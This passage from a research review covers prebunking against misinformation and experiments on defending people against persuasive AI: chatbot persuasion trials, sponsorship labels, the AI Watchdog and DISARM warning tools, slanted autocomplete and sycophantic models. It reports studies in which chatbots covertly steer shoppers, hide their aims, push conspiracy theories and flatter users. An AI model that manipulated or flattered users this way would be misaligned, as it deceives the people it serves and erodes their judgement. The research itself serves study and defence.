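A measure of judgement would subtract F instead of adding it. This matters because every video made people more likely to see a tactic in neutral items. Judging from the reported standard deviations, the long scapegoating video raised H by about 13.7 percentage points and F by about 7.7. This raised the score by 21.4 points but widened the gap between H and F by only 6. The 20-second video about missing context widened the gap by about one point.

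Cross-protection on this task has the same problem, because viewers also found tactics in more of the neutral items about subjects their video had not covered. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar decoy answers, such as "Appeal to conflict", may have confused people. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) reports a similar pattern for three videos about logical fallacies. All three helped people detect the fallacy, but only the one about straw man arguments, which misstate an opponent's view to attack it, improved discernment. The video about moving the goalposts seemed to increase distrust of related content in general.

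Training on one tactic therefore seems likely to give some protection against others, but the more trustworthy measure shows this for only some pairs of tactics, and even the effects on the tactics taught were small.

### From the laboratory to YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of their videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of viewers saw a single question asking which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline presented improving education and dealing with street crime as the only two choices. A control group of users with similar demographics answered the same questions without seeing the advertisement.

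Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than the control group by an h of 0.09, an effect size that compares two percentages and is read on much the same scale as d. If about half of the control group answered correctly, that means four or five more viewers in every hundred did so. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.10, so the overall effect fell just short. The false dichotomies video exceeded that threshold, at 0.13, but the emotional language video did not, at 0.05.

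In the laboratory, the same two videos had effects of 0.68 and 0.49 on recognition. The effects were smaller on YouTube partly because one question gives a noisier score than ten posts do. YouTube viewers were also free to ignore the advertisement, and up to a day passed before they saw the question. Like the Instagram quiz, the YouTube test included no honest headlines, so it could not measure how often viewers would wrongly flag them.

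For the election videos, Google's own surveys on YouTube found an average improvement of 1.53% in correct answers. The campaign reached more than 120 million users. If the figure means percentage points and applies to all of them, about 1.8 million more people could have answered the survey question correctly. That is a respectable result for a short advertisement, as long as answering correctly goes along with some real protection.

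### From spotting a technique to judging truth

Both true and false headlines can use frightening or calm language. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 people to test whether spotting emotional manipulation helps people tell truth from falsehood. They based their headlines on real news, both true and false, and varied whether each one was emotionally manipulative. People who watched an inoculation video became better at spotting the manipulation but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

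A simple model shows when spotting a technique should help. Suppose that people who notice it lower their belief in a headline by an amount Δ, and that the technique appears in a share p_false of false headlines and a share p_true of true ones. The gap between average belief in true and false headlines then grows by:

$$\Delta \times (p_{\text{false}} - p_{\text{true}})$$

If spotting the technique lowers belief by one point on a seven-point scale, and the technique appears in 60% of false headlines and 40% of true ones, the gap in belief between true and false headlines grows by 0.2 points. If the technique is equally common in both, the gap doesn't grow. When an experiment adds emotional manipulation equally often to true and false headlines, the technique is unrelated to falsehood, so it would be surprising if the video alone had helped. The lesson could work better where liars use the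 technique much more than honest people do, but that has to be measured for each technique.

A lesson about emotional language may also teach a caution that many readers already apply. In the two experiments in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, people who saw no fact-check were less likely to believe a false claim when it was worded more emotionally.

Pennycook and colleagues got a better result by combining the video with an *accuracy prompt*, a reminder to think about whether content is true. The combination improved people's ability to tell truth from falsehood by increasing belief in true headlines, but neither the video nor the prompt worked on its own. In the podcast episode *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook says that people deciding what to share often think about whether it is important or makes them look good, and give less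 thought to whether it is true. On this account, the prompt directs attention to a question that the video leaves out. Adding the prompt to an existing video would take only an extra line or two.

### Claims people know little about

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried teaching people about many persuasion tactics at once. They used a language model to identify the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. Their full briefing described the groups, how common each was and which tended to appear together. It also reminded people that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

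The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to the full briefing, one of three partial alternatives or no briefing. Each person then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones, all of the false ones written by AI. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing changed the gap between ratings of true and false claims as follows:

| Claims | Change in the gap, on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% range) |
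|---|---|
| All | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Unfamiliar to the person | 0.42 (0.03 to 0.80) |
| Familiar to the person | 0.04 (−0.43 to 0.50) |

The clearest result in the experiment is that the briefing did not make people generally distrustful. The average rating of true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09. The gain on unfamiliar claims makes sense, because people who don't know the facts have to rely more on how a claim is presented. A test planned in advance also found that the briefings' effect depended on familiarity.

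But the size of that gain is very uncertain, and the briefing may have influenced how people rated their familiarity, since they gave those ratings afterwards. Only 85% of those assigned to the two briefings about persuasion strategies finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, so the finishers may have been more motivated. Guo and colleagues also point out that people who had the full briefing named a taught strategy three times as often when explaining their ratings of false claims. However, they did so in only 4.1% of explanations, so most people either judged the claims in some other way or didn't mention the strategies.

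In the same paper, the researchers also tested the briefing on language models and found much larger effects. When GPT-4o-mini rated the claims as 50 simulated American adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the average gain among real people. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, the gap halved because its ratings of true claims fell. The researchers did not detect a similar drop in people. Simulated participants would have been a poor guide to how well the briefing works on humans.

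The researchers also used the same knowledge of persuasion to generate more convincing falsehoods. In a test with only simulated readers, these fooled the readers slightly more than ordinary AI-written falsehoods did, but briefing the readers more than cancelled the advantage.

### From judgement to conduct

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues tested whether inoculation changes what people post (*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, 2025). They ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X), targeting 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. Half were meant to see a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other half a video about how children learn. The researchers then tracked the emotional language in users' posts and the reliability of the news sites they linked to.

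The researchers found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, 0.47% of the posts with links in each group led to unreliable sites. But because of Twitter's privacy rules, only about 30% of the listed users were targeted, and only about a quarter of those saw a video. At most 7.5% of the sample could have benefited, and the researchers couldn't tell which users those were.

This dilutes any effect of the video, because the average for the whole group would change by only 7.5% as much as viewers' behaviour did. Detecting so small a difference takes about 178 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.075²), so the 967,640 users provided roughly as much information as 5,400 who had all watched. The researchers rightly say they have not shown that inoculation has no effect on behaviour. They also got significant results in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed, which is a good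 reason to distrust field studies that report only one time window.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why a large effect was never likely. The video can prevent someone from sharing a piece of misinformation only if that person:

1. shares misinformation at all;
2. does so by mistake, and not out of political loyalty, for example;
3. is willing to watch such a video;
4. actually watches it and learns from it;
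5. meets misinformation before the lesson fades;
6. would have shared that item without the lesson.

If half of the remaining users dropped out at each of six steps, only 1.6% would be left. A lesson that changes behaviour may also make people share less of everything. The researchers cite a quiz on spotting internet trolls whose players retweeted less overall for a week, which may reflect general caution.

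In a simulated feed, researchers can know who watched the video. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) had 3,832 people scroll through posts and like or share them as they normally would. Partway through, some were shown a video they couldn't skip that taught them about emotional manipulation, while the others watched one on an unrelated subject, such as curling.

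The inoculation reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one of four experiments (d = 0.16). In that experiment, the feed after the video consisted almost entirely of emotionally manipulative posts and their neutral counterparts. When the researchers mixed in posts that used other manipulation techniques, the effect disappeared. There was also no effect in two experiments with real tweets, but these are harder to interpret because an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, and people may have had good reason to share it.

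Wang and colleagues describe this as a problem of transfer. When a researcher asks whether a post is manipulative, people know to apply the lesson, but in a busy feed they have to think of it themselves. The experiments did not test whether participants could still recognise the technique when asked, so they can't show exactly where the lesson failed. They are still the best evidence here about how people behave, and they suggest that people seldom use the lesson without a cue.

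### Other countries and repeated messages

The election videos improved ratings of manipulativeness in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland, but not detectably in the other seven European countries surveyed. Some of that variation is probably chance, because the surveys in Bulgaria, Ireland and Lithuania had only about 550 people each, divided among four groups. Biddlestone and colleagues also cite two experiments in India, one of which found an improvement while the other found none.

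Most experiments also test people on only a few examples, whereas anyone who follows a misleading source will see its messages repeatedly. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* exposed people to 20 real tweets that attacked climate science or climate policy. Some of the 6,816 participants first read one of six inoculation texts, each built around a different idea, such as the scientific consensus, trust in scientists or the importance of accuracy.

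Among people who were not inoculated, the tweets made feelings about climate action less positive by 0.33 standard deviations. They also led people to do less of a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the six texts clearly prevented either change. The researchers could rule out a benefit to people's feelings of 0.20 or more, but a smaller benefit could still have offset much of the harm.

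After just the first tweet, people who had read five of the six texts felt more positive about climate action than those who had read none, by 0.10 to 0.17. This could mean repeated messages weaken inoculation, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and their planned test found no significant evidence that the benefit changed over the 20 tweets.

The texts were also a weak form of inoculation. They warned people about misleading tactics, but most then gave reasons to support climate action or trust scientists without refuting an example of disinformation. That makes them closer to McGuire's supportive defences, which had also given people little protection. All the participants read the texts in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about lessons adapted to local languages and circumstances.

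### Distance from the lesson

One way to order these steps is by how much changes between the lesson and the moment someone needs it. The exact order is a matter of judgement, because the experiments changed different things.

| What the person has to do | What is new since the lesson | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the taught technique in invented posts | The examples | Average d of 0.50 |
| Spot an untaught technique | The technique | Gains for some pairs of tactics |
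| Spot the taught technique on YouTube | The setting, and up to a day's delay | h of 0.09 |
| Judge whether a claim is true | The question | No gain from a video alone; a gain with an accuracy prompt |
| Keep a view through 20 hostile messages | Repeated attacks on the person's own view | No clear protection |
| Avoid sharing manipulative posts in a feed | Nobody asks the person to judge them | A gain only when the feed closely matched the lesson |
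| Resist a chatbot in conversation | The persuader replies to what the person says | Not tested in these studies |
| Notice a slow change in preferences | There may be no persuader, technique or false claim | Not tested in these studies |

A conversation with a chatbot goes a step beyond the social media feed because a chatbot, unlike a post, can answer an objection or try another approach. The user has also usually asked for help, and may be thinking about which hotel to book rather than how the chatbot describes each one. In one respect a conversation may be easier to handle than a feed, since the user deals with one source at a time and can ask it questions.

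Slow change in preferences is even less like the manipulation that inoculation lessons cover. The traveller whose taste drifts towards large hotel chains may never see anything like the examples in a lesson on scapegoating or emotional language.

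## Resisting an AI that is trying to persuade

Lessons designed for headlines may give little protection in a conversation with a chatbot, because the chatbot can respond to what people say. Researchers have recently measured how persuasive chatbots can be and tested whether labels, briefings and live warnings help people resist.

### How persuasive chatbots are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and then rated it again. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters included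 four world champions, and they did worse than AI even though they had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

AI also changed what people did. In a further experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions while following instructions to hide that aim.

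Most of AI's effect on policy opinions wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also signed up for paid studies, and the median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes, longer than many people would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot. Even so, an AI system set up to persuade can now move opinions further in one sitting than any group of humans in these experiments could.

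### What makes a conversation different

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Giving the models details of someone's views or background so they could tailor the argument made little difference, adding less than half a point on average.

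The amount of information mattered much more. In the 2026 experiments, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

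This makes lateral reading hard to apply, because checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than twice as long as a typical conversation. People also cannot rely on sensing when something is false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Even someone who caught every falsehood would still be open to persuasion, because accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones.

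A persuasive chatbot can also feel helpful. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory increased participants' trust in AI slightly more than one that argued against it, and participants found it more collaborative. They had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the chatbot was telling them they might be right.

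An assistant can even help and pressure a user in the same reply. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 528 people in Britain discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant instructed to favour one of them. When the assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, one person said they liked fantasy. The assistant admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was the closer match, then suggested that trying another genre might be exciting. When the person agreed that they enjoyed new things, the assistant praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood* again. Each reply contained useful information about the books, and a reader looking for false statements might find none.

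### Labels and distrust

The simplest defence is to tell people who is behind the advice. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on people's choices. Given the reported margins of error, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share choosing a sponsored book to a rise of about one. The comparison is also less reliable because the group without labels took part about three weeks before the group with them.

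The labels had a clearer effect on whether people noticed the promotion. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. The average score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% with the labels, which is still low given that they identified the sponsored books on screen.

The chatbots' tactics may explain why labels did so little. The tactics most closely linked to people choosing a sponsored book were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't correct an unfairly dull description of its rival. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

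In the experiment with the two Murakami novels, all participants first read that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. About 61% later said it had tried to influence them, and nearly all of them correctly named the book it had favoured. They were still more likely to choose that book. Across all participants, reversing the direction of the steering would have changed about 36% of choices. The effect was somewhat weaker among those who had noticed the steering, but that difference could be due to chance.

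Following the advice was not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had told the assistant to be truthful and some people may have liked the sound of the book. The purchase was hypothetical, so a poor choice cost nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites work in which labels reduced the influence of political arguments but did not eliminate it. Two years later, Hackenburg and colleagues cited work that found no reduction. Any benefit is therefore probably small or limited to certain situations. It should be smallest with chatbots, since their users usually already know they are talking to AI. A label could matter more when a campaign's text messages appear to come from a human volunteer.

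Spearing and colleagues tried a stronger approach in 2025, discrediting AI as a source before people read a misleading article written by AI. In two experiments with 1,223 people, this lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence. People who distrust AI in general still have to work out which of its conclusions to reject, unless a correction identifies them.

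### A watchdog beside the chat

A warning during the conversation can point to a particular reply. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects manipulation. It looks for five patterns:

- flattery;
- favouring a brand;
- claiming human feelings or memories;
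- slipping in a topic that the user never raised;
- encouraging something harmful.

The researchers asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to use one of the five patterns in ten of its 28 replies, and each of those ten replies led to a choice. In one, it warmly described a hotel as "a boutique gem" but gave a single plain sentence to a nearby hotel that was cheaper and had better reviews.

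Some people read a briefing on the patterns beforehand, and some of those also wrote a manipulative message of their own. Others had no briefing but saw the dog's warnings, which they could either dismiss or had to answer in writing. There were 30 people in each group:

| Help received | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
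| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the live warnings that people could dismiss significantly reduced how often they followed the chatbot. For example, half of the people without help (about 15) chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% (about 4) of those who saw these warnings.

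The briefings did not have a statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that they do nothing. People in both briefing groups followed the chatbot about 12 percentage points less often than people without help. A simple calculation that combines the two groups, which the researchers did not do, gives a plausible range of roughly 4 to 20 points for this difference. The gap of about six points between the briefing groups and the group with dismissable warnings could easily be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect small effects reliably, and that a larger experiment might show whether the briefings work.

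The written replies were meant to make people think harder, but they had no detectable benefit. Stopping to answer may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, though the researchers did not measure attention. The comparison between the two kinds of live warning is also too imprecise to show that requiring a reply does harm.

Flagging was rare in every group, and 80% of participants flagged nothing. Flagging is an imperfect measure of noticing manipulation, because people may have felt no need to flag a reply the dog had just barked at. But when participants were asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, their answers did not clearly differ between groups either. The dismissable warnings changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation.

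It is less clear that the warnings improved people's judgement. For eight of the ten choices, people either accepted or declined a suggestion, so someone who declined everything would appear highly resistant. In the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of the dog's alerts came at replies with no planned manipulation, which gave people some reason to decline everything. The paper reports no figures for the choices people made after neutral replies, so the warnings may have put them off good advice as well as bad.

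The study also had no control group whose chatbot made the same suggestions without the manipulation. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of the flattering replies, but they might have accepted many of those suggestions without the flattery. The hotel choice is more convincing evidence, because ratings and prices showed which option was worse.

### Naming the tactic and the motive

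Smith and colleagues gave people much more information than a bark and a prompt to reflect. Their interface, DISARM, works in four steps:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice that people cannot skip warns that it could be manipulative.
2. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply names the kind of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. Anyone who opens a tagged reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be working on them, and the hidden motive it may serve.
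4. A summary, open to the user at any time, shows how often the chatbot has used each tactic.

The chatbot's hidden aim might be, for example, to push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People's belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (d = 0.50).

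DISARM's users also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and trusted its intentions less. Unlike in the AI Watchdog experiment, greater suspicion accompanied greater resistance. However, DISARM lowered people's belief in the chatbot's good intentions (d = 0.84) more than their intention to act on its advice (d = 0.52), so some people who thought worse of the chatbot may still have planned to use its advice.

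DISARM identified the manipulation for users by using its access to the tactic and motive that the chatbot planned before each reply. A real company running a manipulative chatbot would have no reason to share such a plan. Two human readers who tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

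AI Watchdog's classifier, which did work from the text alone, matched the planned manipulation about 80% of the time. But it had to look for only five patterns, compared with DISARM's 17 tactics, and the researchers' instructions made those five fairly blatant. The 78% reduction is therefore best read as what people might achieve with a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has yet built.

DISARM never told users what to believe or suggested a reply, so the resistance came from the users, who had to decide for themselves what to do with the information. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They questioned its reasoning or evidence in 28.4% and carried on cooperatively in 40.5%. People who cooperated more tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

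Everyone with DISARM received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show whether the opening notice alone would have been enough. A rough comparison is the one-paragraph warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, which reduced attitude change by about 48% without any detection. This suggests that people can do much of the resisting themselves once they know what to expect. But without the warning, their chatbot moved people by only about four points, far less than the chatbot in the DISARM experiment or the strongest political persuaders. It is unknown whether a one-paragraph warning would also halve a shift of 14 or 15 points.

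Neither live tool has been shown to provide lasting protection. Each experiment took place in a single session, and nobody tested the participants with the tool switched off. Users might learn to recognise the tactics from repeated explanations, as they would from a booster. They might also come to depend on the alerts and assume that any reply without one is safe. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings could also reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

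A second conversation without the tool, a few weeks later, would help show whether people had learned from the tool or come to depend on it. This follow-up should include an honest chatbot as well as a manipulative one. Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so the experiment could not show whether people would have been wrongly suspicious of good advice.

### Noticing and resisting

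Noticing and resisting are separate outcomes, and a defence can change one without the other:

| Defence | Noticing or distrust | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | More noticing | No clear change |
| Discrediting AI in advance | More distrust | No clear change |
| Briefing before the conversation | No clear change | Possibly lower |
| Live warnings that people can dismiss | No clear change | Lower |
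| Live explanations of tactics and motives | More distrust | Lower |

The result for labels is better evidence of this than a comparison like Fisher and colleagues' between people who noticed a chatbot's bias and people who did not. Those groups may differ in many other ways, whereas the researchers who tested labels decided who saw them.

The defence against deliberate steering with the best evidence is a warning about how a chatbot may try to persuade, shown just before or during the conversation. DISARM reduced persuasion the most, but it had unrealistic access to the chatbot's plans. Orchinik and Rand's warning paragraph reduced it by fewer points, but they tested it on far more people, and anyone could use it without special software. Training that people complete beforehand has less support. The tutorial by Fan and colleagues reduced persuasion in one experiment, but the result was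 imprecise, and AI Watchdog's briefings remain unproven.

All of these warnings were about a chatbot arguing for a position. They may be less effective against influence that does not look like an argument, such as a writing assistant's slanted suggestions.

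## Influence that users do not notice

Email programs and word processors now suggest phrases as people write, and pressing the tab key accepts them. Slanted suggestions may be harder to recognise as persuasion than a chatbot's arguments because they aren't presented as arguments. They may also be harder to disown afterwards because accepted phrases become part of the writer's own text.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

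*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 1,506 people using a writing assistant set up to argue for or against social media. It found that the assistant changed both what people wrote about social media and the opinions they reported afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people.

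In the first study, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

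People who had used the slanted autocomplete were, on average, nearly half a point closer to the position it promoted, on a five-point scale, than people who had written unaided. That is a large shift for an average, equivalent to almost half the group moving one step along the scale, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes.

Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the information alone doesn't explain the whole shift. The researchers attribute part of it to people working the slanted views into their own writing. Attention could also have contributed, since people can skim a list, but a suggestion appears where they are already looking.

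About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the unaided group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. Still, someone could reject a phrase and keep the idea. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. When they put its text into their own words, they kept its framing of the issue. Requarth (2026) similarly argues in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has changed.

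The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied the slanted suggestions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the penalty should be illegal because it breaches the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people with autocomplete shifted towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not.

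Few participants seem to have noticed the influence. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The first measure is crude because it combines two judgements. Someone might find the argument about cruel punishment reasonable while knowing it was one-sided. The second is more direct, and these denials are hard to reconcile with a shift of this size.

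### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote, and debriefed others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected both to help, because similar measures had worked against misinformation.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which gives people a reason to look for errors but not for bias. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said they had told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased, or had been.

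On either account, the warning was only the first step of an inoculation, and no weakened dose, refutation or practice followed. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites an argument that people may not recognise their own fallibility until they confront it, and so need training designed for this purpose. The experiment is therefore evidence against short warnings for autocomplete, but it does not show whether a full inoculation would work.

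Orchinik and Rand's short warning did weaken a political chatbot's influence, but only by about two points out of 100, so the two results may be less contradictory than they look. The autocomplete shift was nearly half a point on a scale with four points between its ends, or about 12% of the range. If a warning removed 2% of the range here too, the shift would shrink by only 0.08 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. People may also find it easier to discount what a chatbot tells them than what they have just written themselves.

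Telling people about the sponsorship afterwards also had little effect in the bookshop experiment. Salvi and colleagues found that the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had talked to the persuading chatbot, by 3.2 points among those whose chatbot had described the books neutrally, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. The last drop is small enough to be chance. Some of the fall in the first group may therefore be a reaction to hearing about sponsorship at all, rather than a correction for having been persuaded.

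The autocomplete experiments tested steering, because the researchers chose the direction of the bias. A commercial assistant might lean one way without anyone intending it, and its suggestions might feel much the same to the user. But its slant would probably be weaker and less consistent than one researchers had written into the instructions, so the half-point shift is not an estimate of ordinary autocomplete's effect. Each person also used the assistant only once, and nobody checked whether their opinions later moved back. Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an American election, but a survey answer given minutes after writing an essay is weak evidence of how someone would vote.

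### Learning a machine's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first measured a bias that people already had. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

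The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these answers. The network answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. People answer such a hard task inconsistently, and a network that can't predict individual answers well can improve its score by favouring the more common answer. To check this explanation, they trained the same network on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad". It then gave that answer every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it.

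A new group of 50 people first judged faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets with the network. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their mind. They switched on about a third of the occasions when it disagreed with them, but the more important result concerns the answers they gave *before* seeing the network's. These became more biased as the session went on. Other groups did the same task with different partners, or with a false description of the partner:

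| Partner | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network, described as a person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People, described as AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | No significant change | No significant change |

The network's answers and its label both contributed to people's bias. Its answers were more biased than a human partner's, and people learned more from it when they knew it was a machine, perhaps because they expected a machine to be better at the task. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that it is sensible to trust a partner who seems more accurate, but this trust also led people to adopt the network's bias.

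The researchers used another task to find out what people believed about this kind of influence. 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, working in turn with three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors in both directions. The correct algorithm made people more accurate. After working with the biased one, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before, a shift of roughly 8% of the algorithm's error. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with a biased algorithm, and for longer, and their estimates ended up about 5 points too high.

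On a standardised measure, the biased algorithm made people more biased by about as much as the correct one made them more accurate. Yet people said that the correct algorithm had influenced them more, and rated the biased one's influence no differently from that of the algorithm with random errors. Their sense of being influenced was therefore a poor guide to which algorithm was biasing them. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's effect, but the ratings show only that people ranked the influences wrongly, since they could also have overestimated the correct algorithm's effect.

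In a final experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men made up 85% of the managers it produced, well above their real share of the job. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. Each set of three pictures was on screen for a second and a half, about as long as someone scrolling on a phone might spend on an image.

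The experiments with faces and pictures are closer to drift than the autocomplete study is, because nobody chose the direction of the bias. They also show one way drift could build up, with people learning from a system that had itself learned from people. But the judgements were quick and the stakes low, and people have less invested in whether a blurred crowd of faces looks sad than in their opinion about the death penalty. The researchers also did not test whether the effects lasted.

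### Flattery that passes for fairness

A man tells a chatbot that he has spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he is unemployed. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) quotes one model's reply to a question of this kind. The reply called the behaviour "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. With its measured tone and no gushing praise, the reply could easily pass for an outside opinion.

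In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

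After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. The Decoder reports that the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026 has three experiments, and that a single flattering reply made people less willing to apologise.

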